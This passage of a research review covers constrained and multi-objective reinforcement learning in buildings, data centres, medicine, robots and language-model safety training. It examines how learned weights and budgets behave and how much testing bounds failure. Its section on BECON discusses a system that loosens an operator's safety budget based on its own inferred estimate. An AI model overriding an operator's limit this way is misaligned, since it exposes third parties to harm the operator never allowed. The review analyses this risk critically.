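Building control has competing goals, low energy use and a comfortable temperature, and the comfort band sets a natural limit. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of handling that band in a detailed simulation of a Brussels house with a heat pump and underfloor heating. The first adds discomfort to the reward with a weight, and the paper tests 12 weights from 0.02 to 2. The second requires zero discomfort. Discomfort is measured in kelvin-hours, and one kelvin-hour is an hour spent one degree outside the band. The table gives averages over three 14-day test periods.

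| Controller | Energy (kWh per m²) | Discomfort (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated house's ordinary controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC, weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| SAC with a limit of zero | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| Predictive control, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| Predictive control with a hard limit | 2.30 | 4.3 |

Predictive control, the established alternative to reinforcement learning, uses a model of the house to plan the next 24 hours and replans at every step. Both methods saved energy at a weight of 2. But with a target of zero discomfort, SAC went from using 16% less energy to using 12% more, and the house was still outside the band part of the time.

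No controller could have met the limit, because a test could begin with the house already too cold, or too warm with no cooling available. The Lagrange multiplier rises whenever discomfort is above the limit, and with a limit of zero it can never fall. It reached the designers' ceiling of 100 in all ten training runs. The "hard" limit therefore acted as a fixed weight of 100 on discomfort, and a ceiling of 50 would have produced a different controller. The zero-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues doesn't apply here, since it requires a policy that meets the limit with some margin.

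The weights were also hard to use. At the lowest settings, the controllers didn't heat the house at all, and discomfort reached 2,390 kelvin-hours. Most of the change in energy use came between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4, which is less than a fifth of the range from 0.02 to 2 on a linear scale. Avoiding one more kelvin-hour of discomfort took less than 1 kWh for the whole house in the middle of the range, but about 25 kWh for SAC between a weight of 2 and the zero limit.

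Liebeskind and colleagues trained a separate policy for each weight, so they did not test adaptation. This domain may not need it, because training a policy took about ten minutes on a powerful graphics card once they had found good settings. A company could train dozens of policies and let the customer pick one. A single adjustable policy is more valuable when there are many objectives or when each training run takes days.

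A bigger obstacle is that weights don't carry over from one building to another. A draughty house takes more energy to warm by each degree, so a weight that keeps a well-insulated flat comfortable could leave the house cold. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark with thousands of simulated buildings, calls it extremely challenging, if not impossible, to define the same trade-off in every building with one set of weights. It instead rescales energy and comfort for each building, using a baseline controller's performance. Liu and colleagues, who tested C-MORL at different levels of insulation, add that heating equipment and location also change how a building responds.

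Some requirements don't have to be weighted against other objectives. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, describes systems that treat indoor air quality as a primary constraint. The building gets its minimum ventilation whatever the learned policy does and however its objectives are weighted. This is the same idea as a safety filter, and it is easy to apply here because the system controls fan airflow directly.

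### A comfort budget in an occupied home

The closest thing to a live test of an adjustable limit comes from a controller that doesn't use reinforcement learning. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (Shi and Jones, 2026) lets the user set how much discomfort is acceptable on average. Every 15 minutes, the controller adds this allowance to a running total and subtracts the discomfort that occurred. While the total is positive, the controller may let the temperature drift up to half a degree outside the normal band to save energy. If the total is negative, it aims for a narrower band than usual.

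Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' robot also adjusted its behaviour to a running record of cost, but it could have bad early episodes because the cost was averaged over the long run. Shi and Jones reduce that risk by starting with the narrow band and limiting how far it can widen, however much credit there is.

The controller ran in an occupied home for six days at each of three discomfort budgets. The table shows the budgets and results, converted to average degrees outside the band. It also includes three two-day runs of ordinary predictive control, which uses a weight on discomfort instead of a budget.

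| Setting | Average degrees outside the band |
|---|---|
| Budget of 0.06 | 0.058 |
| Budget of 0.12 | 0.111 |
| Budget of 0.20 | 0.114 |
| Weight of 50 | 0.023 |
| Weight of 5 | 0.062 |
| Weight of 1 | 0.215 |

The system stayed within all three budgets, even though a window was open during one run. The run with the loosest budget used a little over half of it, because mild weather kept the house warm with little heating. Changing the weights also changed the outcome in the expected direction, but a resident who chose a weight of 5 could not know that it meant 0.062 degrees, or whether it would mean the same in January.

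This is good evidence that people can usefully set a budget in physical units on a running system. The weather differed between runs, so the study can't show how much energy each budget saved. The controller also needs a model that predicts the room temperature several hours ahead, which is easier to build for a heated floor than for a walking robot.

Reinforcement learning has also run in an occupied house. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that it saved 20.9% of energy, compared with 18.1% for model predictive control. As Liebeskind and colleagues point out, the confidence intervals overlap, so neither method clearly saved more.

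### Cooling systems in live use

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the longest live test of reinforcement learning covered here, in a commercial data centre in China. The team trained a policy on the centre's operating records, then let it control the fans and water valves of the cooling units in two server rooms for more than 2,000 hours during 2024. The ratio of cooling energy to server energy fell by 14% to 21%, and the team observed no temperature violations.

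The operator first let the policy control 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room, then 6, and finally all of them. In one comparison, the policy ran for 14 days and the old controller for the next 14, and both kept the cold aisles below 25°C. The policy used less energy at every level of server load, although outside conditions may explain some of the saving because the runs took place on different dates.

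The safety limit is part of the reward. For each temperature sensor in the cold aisles, the policy loses an amount proportional to

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{\,T-\rho}\big),$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $\rho$ the threshold. Before weighting, this is 0.13 at two degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 2.13 at two degrees above. The policy therefore has a reason to stay well below the threshold, but nothing in the formula forbids crossing it if the energy saving is large enough. The balance depends on four coefficients that the engineers set. An operator who was given a dial for the energy coefficient would also be changing how much the policy cares about overheating, which is the problem Li and colleagues describe with treating cost as one more weighted objective.

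The production results compare the learned policy with the old controller, but don't compare different sets of coefficients. They do show a different kind of adaptation, as the policy adjusted its cooling when the server load changed. Zhan and colleagues limited their riskier comparisons to a small test room with 22 servers. Two other learning methods used less energy there but let the cold aisle overheat, so not every algorithm would have behaved safely in the data centre.

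DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane ran a similar trial earlier. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial sites. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the software could guarantee the constraints on actions, such as which settings the policy could choose, but could only predict whether future sensor readings would meet theirs. A user's new preference might well break the sensor constraints, because it could lead the plant into conditions where the predictions are poor.

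Sources disagree on whether the cooling of Google's own data centres counts as a deployment of reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes it as one, but the economics survey doesn't count it without a public primary source showing that the controller was more than predictive control. Requiring such a source seems right, and the two commercial sites are stronger evidence anyway.

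Engineers also disagree about whether to train policies in a simulator. Meta, in *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), chose a simulator because a policy that learned online might breach service requirements or let equipment overheat. Zhan and colleagues avoided simulators, arguing that accurate ones are too hard to build for a server room. Both wanted to keep an untrained policy away from the servers. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments. It also describes a system that corrected unsafe actions after the policy proposed them, which led to far fewer temperature violations than penalties in the reward did.

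### Power systems

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulates an electricity storage system that charges and discharges in response to demand, renewable supply and the market price. The method learns its rewards from comparisons and trains one policy that takes the weights as an input, so an operator can change priorities after training by entering new weights. The test covers the trade-off between objectives but sets no limit on harm, whereas a real grid has hard limits on voltage and on the load each line can carry.

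Some evidence comes from live use in individual power plants. The 2024 review of power systems lists DeepThermal among its deployment cases. DeepThermal learned from historical records how to control combustion in coal-fired and other thermal generating units, under constraints. Like the cooling trials, it had a fixed task, and its main advantage was also plentiful records from a plant that operators already knew how to run safely.

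### Medical treatment

The best medical evidence among these studies comes from Kwon, Lamp and Feng's work on simulated diabetes patients. The algorithms that met their targets on the training patient all missed them on new patients under the same preferences.

An adjustable policy would be useful for insulin dosing because patients' priorities differ. One patient might accept slightly higher glucose for fewer dangerous lows, and another might want fewer injections. But patients also respond differently to the same dose, so when a doctor adjusted the weights for a new patient, both the priorities and the body's response would change at once. Recorded data would not resolve this problem, because a patient's records show what happened under the treatment they received, not what a different dose would have done.

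### Helpful and harmless language models

For a language model, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the reply. Early preference training used a single judgement for each pair of replies, so a rater comparing a thorough but dangerous answer with a polite refusal had to weigh helpfulness against harm. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, raters choose the more helpful reply and, in a separate judgement, the less harmful one. They also mark each reply as safe or unsafe.

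The reward model learns from the helpfulness judgements, and the cost model learns from the harmlessness judgements, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. Training then uses a Lagrange multiplier to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit. This is the same kind of constrained problem as training a robot with a speed limit, except that the reward and cost both come from models of human opinion.

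PbCRL's language test used this dataset, so language is the only one of PbCRL's three domains with human labels. The model trained was Llama-3.2-1B, which is tiny by current standards, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged its replies.

| Method | Win rate, helpfulness | Win rate, harmlessness | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.5% | 60.7% | −0.57 |
| RLSF | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.10 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | −2.97 |
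| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% | −3.03 |

PbCRL did best on every measure, though its lead over Safe RLHF is small except on harmlessness, and the researchers call the experiment preliminary. The cost column is the least informative, because PPO's average cost is on the safe side of zero even though PPO won on harmlessness only 61% of the time. As with robots, a safe average can hide a few very harmful results, and a person trying to misuse the model will look for the prompts that produce them.

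Another approach sets an adjustable minimum for harmlessness. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) presents MOPO, which maximises one objective while keeping the others above chosen thresholds. Agnihotri varied the harmlessness threshold to trace out a Pareto front, and reports that the method scales to models with billions of parameters. Like a budget for a robot, the threshold lets designers ask for more humour or detail without lowering the harmlessness they require.

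MOPO applies its thresholds while it optimises the model, so a new threshold appears to need another round of optimisation. PbCRL also fixes its limit during training. We therefore can't tell from either result how safety changes when a user adjusts the trade-off at the time of use. A system could allow such adjustments by accepting weights for the objectives along with the prompt, or by blending the outputs of several models. It would then need to be tested for harmlessness at every available setting, with prompts from people trying to cause harm, because an attacker would choose the setting as well as the prompt.

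### Which difficulties recur

The table sets the main tests side by side. Shi and Jones's controller is the only one that doesn't use reinforcement learning.

| Test | Objective | Limit on harm | What changed after training | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, PbCRL | Progress | Learned from comparisons | Nothing | Simulator |
| Traffic lights | Bus priority and other traffic | Penalty for infeasible requests | Weights | Simulator |
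| Robot arm, PrefO2O | Completing the task | None | Nothing | Simulator, then a real arm |
| Heating, Liebeskind and colleagues | Low energy use | Comfort band | Nothing | Simulator |
| Heating, Shi and Jones | Low energy use | Comfort budget | Budget | Simulator and occupied home |
| Energy storage | Several goals | None | Weights | Simulator |
| Cooling, Zhan and colleagues | Low energy use | Temperature penalty | Server load | Live data centre |
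| Diabetes | Glucose in range | Clinical risk index | Patient | Simulator |
| Language model, PbCRL | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Nothing | Human comparisons |

No row in the table includes a test in which a user changes the weights of a learned policy on a live system while a separate limit stays in force. This gap is therefore not limited to legged robots.

One likely reason is that evidence for safety tends to come from a system's existing behaviour. PbCRL needed new labels once its policy behaved differently from the old runs. The data centre's records covered a narrow range because conventional controllers had produced them. New weights are meant to change behaviour, so they move a policy towards the edge of what anyone has measured, in robots and cooling plants alike.

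Requests that cannot be met also arise in several domains, and each system handles them differently. The heating system's multiplier rose to its upper limit, the traffic controller incurred a penalty, and Shi and Jones's controller exceeded the band by as little as possible. None of these responses is wrong, but a user who asks for zero discomfort should know which one to expect.

The time available to step in varies much more. A house takes hours to cool down, so a resident can notice the problem and override the controller. Operators at the data centre could keep seven of its eleven cooling units on the old system while they tested the new policy on the other four. A walking robot has to recover within a fraction of a second, and a new policy can't be tried on only some of its legs first.

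How hard it is to measure safety also depends on the domain. Buildings and data centres have cheap thermometers that directly show whether the limit holds, and a budget in kelvin-hours means the same thing in every house. A robot arm needs extra sensors to tell a firm grip from a damaging one. For a language model, the constrained cost is another model's estimate of what raters would object to. Its units have no meaning outside that model, so an operator can't check a limit of zero with an instrument.

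## What if the stated preferences or limits are wrong, or change?

A user who wants a robot or a heating system to behave differently has to say so in numbers, and most tests of adaptation assume the numbers are right. They can be wrong in several ways, with very different consequences.

In the dry-floor example with policies A, B and C and a budget of 25, a user who cares more about battery life might enter weights of 0.8/0.2 when 0.3/0.7 would describe their priorities better. The robot would then run B instead of C. By the user's real priorities, B is worth 0.0 and C is worth 0.2, so the mistake loses a little performance, but B's cost of 20 is still within the budget. Outdated weights have the same effect. If 0.8/0.2 was right in the morning and the user forgot to change it in the evening, a reminder would be enough.

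A wrong budget is more serious. If an operator enters 25 on a site where the right budget is 10, the robot runs B at twice the acceptable cost, and every monitor shows it within the limit. A budget that is too low, such as 4, rules out every policy.

In all these cases, a correct number exists and somebody could supply it. That isn't true if the cost function doesn't measure the harm. For example, if it counts collisions with shelves but not near misses with people, the robot could be dangerous even when the weights and budget are exactly what the operator intended.

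### Why better adaptation can't repair a bad cost

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), on agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, distinguishes between a hazard that the cost omits and one that the cost includes but the model underestimates. More data can correct an underestimate, and a penalty like SPiDR's can guard against one. Neither helps with a hazard that designers left out, because there is no measurement of it to compare with a prediction.

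An underestimated cost can be hard to correct even when violations are detected. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and a cost budget of zero. The safe action has a reward and cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward and cost of 1. The data contained no example of the unsafe event, so the cost model predicts 0 for both. The policy maximises reward minus the multiplier times the predicted cost, so the unsafe action scores 1 and the safe action scores 0 at any multiplier. The training program measures the real cost and keeps raising the multiplier, but the policy still doesn't learn which action to avoid. If no sensor registered the event, the violation would also go undetected.

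Adapting to new preferences or limits can't reliably correct for a hazard that the cost leaves out. Suppose two policies both have a measured cost of 10, but one of them passes dangerously close to people. Any budget will either allow both or forbid both. If the dangerous policy is also faster, a user who asks for speed will get the dangerous one. Inferring the request from demonstrations or recent behaviour doesn't help, since those records contain the same incomplete cost. Changing the weights might favour the safer policy, but only by luck.

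Fixing the error requires new information about harm, such as another sensor or people's judgements of what went wrong. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* found that such judgements can also mislead, especially about rare but very severe harm.

### Treating the request as evidence

Adaptation can do more about errors in the weights and the budget. Bui and Huynh (2026), in *BECON*, treat the numbers a user enters as a noisy reading of what the user currently wants, and compute a second estimate from the last few steps of operation. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, receives the recent states, actions, rewards and costs, along with the weights and budgets the user stated at each step. It produces inferred weights, an inferred budget and an uncertainty $u_i$ for each objective. The uncertainty sets a gate,

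$$\alpha_i=\alpha_{\max}\,e^{-u_i},$$

which is the share of trust that goes to the inferred value. Writing $\hat\omega$ and $\hat B$ for the stated weights and budget, the policy then uses

$$\tilde\omega=\Pi\big((1-\alpha)\odot\hat\omega+\alpha\odot\omega^{\text{inf}}\big),\qquad \tilde B=(1-\bar\alpha)\,\hat B+\bar\alpha\,B^{\text{inf}}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each objective has its own gate, and $\bar\alpha$ is the average gate. $\Pi$ adjusts the result so that the weights are non-negative and sum to one. With no history, every gate is zero and the policy follows the user's stated preferences.

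Suppose the stated budget is 10, the inferred budget is 4 and the average gate is 0.5. The policy then uses a budget of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If the true limit is 4, this is better than using 10 but still lets the robot exceed the limit by 75%.

Bui and Huynh prove that averaging the two estimates minimises squared error. If their errors are independent and unbiased, the best gate is the variance of the stated value divided by the sum of both variances, which is 0.5 when the estimates are equally reliable. But squared error penalises a budget that is 3 too high the same as one that is 3 too low, although the two mistakes are not equally serious for a safety limit.

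The budget also has no gate of its own, so when the network is confident about whether the user wants speed or battery life, it gives more weight to its estimate of the safety limit, although knowing the preference may reveal little about the limit.

A deeper problem is that the second estimate's evidence about the true weights and budget comes from the earlier stated values. In the paper's formal setup, the rewards and costs depend only on the robot's state and action, so they would be the same whatever the user wanted. The network can average out random noise in the stated values, but if an operator enters 10 and means 4 every time, nothing in the history shows that the true value is 4. A history that recorded people pressing the stop button or pushing the robot away would be more informative. Bui and Huynh assume that the history is informative enough to identify the true request, and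 list this assumption among the method's limits.

### How much history to use

A longer history averages out more noise, but it also contains more steps from before the user's last change of mind. If $L$ is the number of steps and $m$ is the furthest the true budget can move in one step, the average error in the inferred budget is at most

$$\frac{A}{\sqrt L}+\frac{m\,(L+1)}{2},$$

where $A$ measures how noisy the evidence is. The weights have a bound of the same form. The table uses invented values of $A=4$ and $m=0.1$.

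| Steps of history | Noise | Staleness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 4.10 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 12 | 1.15 | 0.65 | 1.80 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 3.25 | 3.75 |

A history of about 12 steps is best here. If the budget could change eight times as fast, the best length would fall to about 3. The noise term assumes that the history identifies the true budget, so the bound doesn't cover an operator who always enters the wrong number.

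The experiments roughly fit this pattern. On a version of Ant with four objectives, the average weighted reward per step under changing requests was 7.33 with no history, 8.60 with four steps of history and 7.94 with sixteen. HalfCheetah with five objectives also did best with four steps, at 6.98, but it scored 4.16 with eight and 5.92 with sixteen. The bound doesn't explain the dip at eight steps, which may just be variation between training runs.

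### Should a system ever loosen its own limit?

If the operator instead sets a budget of 4 and the network infers 10, reversing the numbers in the earlier example, BECON's rule treats the case the same way and the fused budget is again 7. This lets the system cause 75% more harm than its operator allowed.

There may be good reasons to loosen a limit. An operator may have set it for a crowded shift and left it in place overnight, when excess caution wastes hours in an empty building. Too much caution can also be a hazard, for instance if a robot stops in a doorway that people need.

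The reasons against seem stronger. The operator loses some performance if the budget is too tight, but if it is too loose, someone can be injured who neither chose the limit nor benefits from the extra speed. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) argues that a user's preference should not always override safety or the protection of third parties. A preference guessed by a network has less claim to override them than one the user stated. A feedback loop is also possible, because the network's inputs include recent costs and it could learn to treat high costs that nobody stopped as acceptable. The budget would then rise, and costs would rise with it. Bui and Huynh don't report such a spiral, but their rule contains nothing to prevent one.

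A one-way rule would deal with most of this. The policy would use the lower of the stated budget and the fused one, so the system could tighten the limit by itself but would have to ask a person before loosening it. If the stated budget is 4 and the inferred budget is 10, the limit stays at 4. If the stated budget is 10 and the inferred budget is 4, the limit is 7, though a stricter rule that took the lower of the stated and inferred budgets would set it at 4. The drawback is that random errors in the inferred value can then only push the limit down, sometimes below anything the robot can achieve. That is acceptable if the limit is on injuries, but averaging is fine if the worst outcome is a slightly cool room.

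Another option is to ask users for both a soft and a hard bound, as *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) does. A system could adjust the soft bound freely and treat the hard one as fixed. In the paper's user study, 21 online workers chose AI-generated magazine covers, balancing realism against vivid colour to match a goal the researchers had assigned. The study therefore doesn't show how well people can state their own safety limits.

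Designers also have to decide which quantities count as preferences. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a robot that turns conversational feedback into weights. The paper treats avoiding collisions as a core requirement, but distance from people, speed and efficiency as preferences. If the robot misread a request, it could pass closer to someone than they would like without breaking any core requirement.

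### What BECON's tests could and couldn't detect

Bui and Huynh first tested fixed requests, training each method for a million steps with five seeds. Eight of the nine continuous tasks were versions of Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Humanoid in the MuJoCo simulator. The ninth was a large office building with nine objectives: comfort, energy use and smooth operation for each of three groups of rooms. Counting only policies that stayed within the budget, BECON had the largest hypervolume on all nine tasks.

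BECON's average gain over the next best method was 98%, but two tasks account for most of that, and the median gain was 36%. The gain on the building was 10%. BECON also led on two tasks with discrete actions, by about 7% on LunarLander and 5% on Minecart, a simulated mining task. The four comparison methods, which include C-MORL and COLA, have no mechanism for keeping a cost within a budget. The comparison leaves out PDOA, which handles weights and budgets together.

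In the second test, which is closer to the paper's subject, the true weights and budget changed every 50 steps, the stated weights contained noise, and the stated budget arrived 20 steps late. These results do not include Minecart, LunarLander or Hopper. The table gives the average weighted reward per step under the true weights, and the highest violation rate among three comparison methods.

| Task | BECON | Best other method | Highest violation rate, other methods |
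|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 objectives | 4.68 | 4.32 | 0 |
| Ant, 3 objectives | 3.64 | 3.17 | 0.0008 |
| Ant, 4 objectives | 9.33 | 8.57 | 0 |
| Ant, 5 objectives | 3.75 | 3.20 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 objectives | 4.58 | 4.41 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 objectives | 5.63 | 5.03 | 0.0024 |
| Humanoid, 2 objectives | 4.45 | 3.37 | 0 |
| Building, 9 objectives | 7.08 | 7.03 | 0 |

BECON earned the most reward on every task, though its lead on the building task is under 1% and the results have no error margins. It also had no violations, which Bui and Huynh present as evidence of strict compliance. But the other methods had none in 21 of their 24 results, so this measure could hardly distinguish a method that tracks the budget from one that ignores it.

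This is because the cost is defined as 0.01 times the average squared motor command. On most of these tasks a command is at most 1 in size, so the cost can't exceed 0.01. The drifting budget ranged from 0.005 to 0.020, so on those tasks no policy could have exceeded it in the upper two thirds of that range. Nor could any policy have exceeded the budget in the test with fixed requests, which was exactly 0.01. Hopper accepts larger commands, and there COLA and another method, GPI-LS, had no policy within the budget, so Hopper would have been the most informative task to include in the drift test.

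Removing BECON's penalty for exceeding the budget supports the same conclusion. On the two-objective Ant, the average cost rose only from 0.00155 to 0.00160, so the penalty had very little effect. The cost also nearly duplicates one of the goals. In the two-objective HalfCheetah, the energy reward falls by the sum of the squared commands, and the cost is the same sum divided by 600. A limit on effort is a legitimate constraint, but it has little to do with preventing harm to people.

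BECON did violate limits less often than COLA in a smaller test with tighter limits. With a fixed budget of 0.005 on the building, BECON had no violations and COLA had a violation rate of 100%. On the five-objective HalfCheetah, the rates were 0% and 55%. This is good evidence that training with a limit works better than training without one, but it doesn't show that BECON can follow a changing limit, because the limits in this test didn't change.

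The benefit of using the inferred estimate also varied. Bui and Huynh changed $\alpha_{\max}$, which limits how much the system can rely on its own inference. Compared with no reliance, the best setting raised the reward by about 2% on the two-objective HalfCheetah, 1% on the four-objective Ant and 31% on the five-objective HalfCheetah. When full reliance was allowed, the reward on the five-objective HalfCheetah fell from 5.31 to 1.66, and the method found no useful front. Relying too heavily on inference can therefore produce much worse results than using the stated preferences alone.

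Bui and Huynh list further limits. BECON restricts the cost at each step and doesn't track how much of a total budget remains, so it can't reserve some of that budget for a risky stretch later. The environment stayed the same throughout, but in real use, the floor might become wet just as a request changes. They have not tried the method on a physical system.

### Safety rules that a crowd shares

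If nobody can specify the penalty for unsafe behaviour, designers might learn it from people who want different things but agree on what is dangerous. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) model each person's judgement of a run as the sum of a personal reward and a shared penalty for every unsafe step. If the penalty is large enough, everyone prefers any safe run to any unsafe one, and a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons will also rank every safe run above every unsafe one.

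For runs of 100 steps with personal rewards of up to 1 point per step, the penalty is large enough for the proof only if it exceeds 200, so that no amount of progress could make up for one unsafe step. People may think no amount of progress makes up for hitting a pedestrian, but they probably don't think that about scuffing a box.

A single reward model also learns the crowd's goals. If most of the comparisons come from people who like a slow robot, the model will reward slowness, and adding it to the reward for an urgent delivery will discourage the robot from hurrying. Lin and Brown instead learn a set of skills. Their program infers from each person's comparisons the kind of behaviour that person prefers, and trains a low-level policy for each kind. For a new task, a second policy, trained only on the task reward, chooses among these skills at every step. Since every skill should avoid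 what the crowd considers unsafe, combinations of them should mostly avoid it too.

They tested this on six tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium. In the table, a reward of 1 equals the reward earned by a method with access to the true safety penalty, and a cost of 1 equals the cost incurred by a policy trained only on the task reward.

| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
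| Task reward plus the crowd's reward model | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Learned skills, two versions | 0.93 and 0.92 | 0.03 and 0.02 |
| True safety penalty | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The skills method removed almost all of the unsafe behaviour and kept most of the reward, although one version still had 17% of the unsafe policy's cost on one navigation task. When one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as the others, the method's average reward and cost changed by less than 0.02, while those of the combined reward changed by at least 0.1. In a toy language test with a single question, the skills method chose no harmful replies, while the policy trained only on the task reward had a cost of 0.24.

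A program generated all the labels from a known formula, so the study shows that the method can recover a safety consensus when one exists, but not that real crowds have one. When Lin and Brown flipped some labels at random, safety got worse but the task reward barely changed, so a team that watched only the task reward would miss the problem. A crowd also can't report a hazard that none of its members noticed.

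### Do people have weights to recover?

All the methods that infer a person's weights for the objectives assume that such weights exist. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023), which infers them from demonstrations, comparisons or written instructions, explicitly states the usual assumptions that each person's preference is a weighted sum of the objectives and that it stays constant.

The best recent test of the weighted sum is *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), in which Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues asked 26 people from academic communities to compare possible results of the US system for allocating donor hearts. Each result had six measures, including the years of life gained per heart, survival on the waiting list and the transplant rate for disadvantaged patients. A program chose each question to narrow down the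 weights that fit the earlier answers, and needed about 40 questions per person.

The researchers then asked ten new questions. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80% without the cases that people called too close to judge. Guessing between the two options would give about 50%. The 80% rises to 93.6% if predictions also count as correct when the two options' scores under the weights are within 0.1 of each other, so most of the errors were on near ties. For the 13 people who had explained their reasoning in words, the weights predicted 82.3% of the answers, while the best of three language models with access to those explanations predicted 79.2%.

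This is encouraging, since a few numbers captured most of people's choices. But the study excluded people who gave up early, and the participants disagreed. The average weight on transplants for patients who are biologically hard to match was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. An allocation policy trained on the average weights scored 95% of the best possible result by those weights, compared with 66% for the current policy, but both scores would be quite different under some participants' own weights.

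The wrong predictions could mean that people don't think in weighted sums, or that they would answer differently on another day. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) supports the second explanation. It asked people to choose between kidney patients in several sessions, and models fitted to the same person's answers from different sessions made significantly different predictions. For a system like BECON, this makes it harder to tell a noisy signal from a change of mind. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), which interviewed lay people about the same kind of choice, questions how well such models capture moral reasoning.

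Whether a weighted sum can represent people's preferences also depends on the quantities it adds. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), people taught a robot arm to play mini golf by comparing shots that varied only in speed and angle. A weighted sum of speed and angle can favour the hardest shot or the softest, but never a moderate one. After 15 questions, a more flexible model predicted people's answers significantly better than the weighted sum did. Designers could also solve this by replacing speed with the distance from a target speed, but only if they knew that people wanted a moderate shot.

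The choice of units can also change what the robot does. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) points out that the effect of a weight depends strongly on how designers scale the criteria and on the shape of the Pareto front. With weights of 0.4/0.6 and a budget of 25, the robot in the running example chooses B, which scores 1.0 against 0.6 for C. If an engineer then records energy in units half as large, B scores −0.8 and C scores 0, so the robot switches to C although the user's priorities haven't changed.

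PDOA relies on demonstrations, which can also misrepresent what a person wants. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), 15 people trained a robot arm using either five demonstrations or one demonstration and 15 comparisons. In several cases, the system that used only demonstrations gave obstacle avoidance more weight than the person wanted. That error is cautious, but a clumsy demonstration could just as easily suggest that someone doesn't mind a near miss. Such errors are hard to check because nobody knows a person's true weights. *CRED* (2026) avoids this problem by telling participants what to prefer, such as routes that don't pass over electronics. This makes it possible to measure how accurately people communicate an assigned goal, but not whether they know their own.

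Even perfectly consistent answers may leave a person's objectives unclear. Drago and colleagues prove that, under their model, unlimited comparisons reveal the total value a person puts on each run, but not the separate objectives if there are three or more. For example, one drive might be 3 points better than another on speed and equal on comfort and safety. The model predicts the same answers if the drive is instead 2 points better on both speed and comfort and 1 point worse on safety, because the differences have the same sum and the same spread. With two objectives, the only remaining doubt is which is which and how strongly they conflict.

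This matters more for an adjustable policy than for a fixed one. A team that never changes the weights is unaffected, because the policy that is best for the total is correct either way. But a weight labelled "safety" might control a mixture of safety and comfort, so raising it could have unintended effects. Asking people to judge safety separately, as Safe RLHF does, removes much of the doubt. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* similarly recommends recording the reasons behind each comparison, since a choice between two drives doesn't by itself show whether the person was thinking about the speed or the cyclist.

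## How much testing would be enough?

Even when a user's weights and budget are right, the operator still needs to know how often the policy fails with them. The plainest evidence is a series of trials in which nothing goes wrong. If every trial has the same chance $p$ of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ clean trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that clean trials leave open at 95% confidence:

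$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}\quad\text{for large } n.$$

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Mousa and colleagues ran five trials per condition on the Go2. Five trials can reveal a large difference between settings, but a robot that fails almost half the time could still complete all five without a failure. Even the last row may not be good enough, because a delivery robot that makes 200 trips a day and fails once in a thousand would fail about every five days.

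Any failure during testing raises the number of trials needed. According to *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), after $k$ failures in $N$ runs, the probability of a safe run follows a Beta distribution with parameters $N-k$ and $k+1$. With no failures, this matches the table. With one failure, bounding the failure rate at one in a thousand takes about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995. Even a robot that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995.

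It is also hard to make trials independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, warns that trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous session. Suppose a team runs 3,000 trials without a failure, in 30 sessions of 100, and a tenth of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between sessions. After the usual correction, these count as roughly 275 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Testing more robots on more floors would help more than running another thousand trials in the same room.

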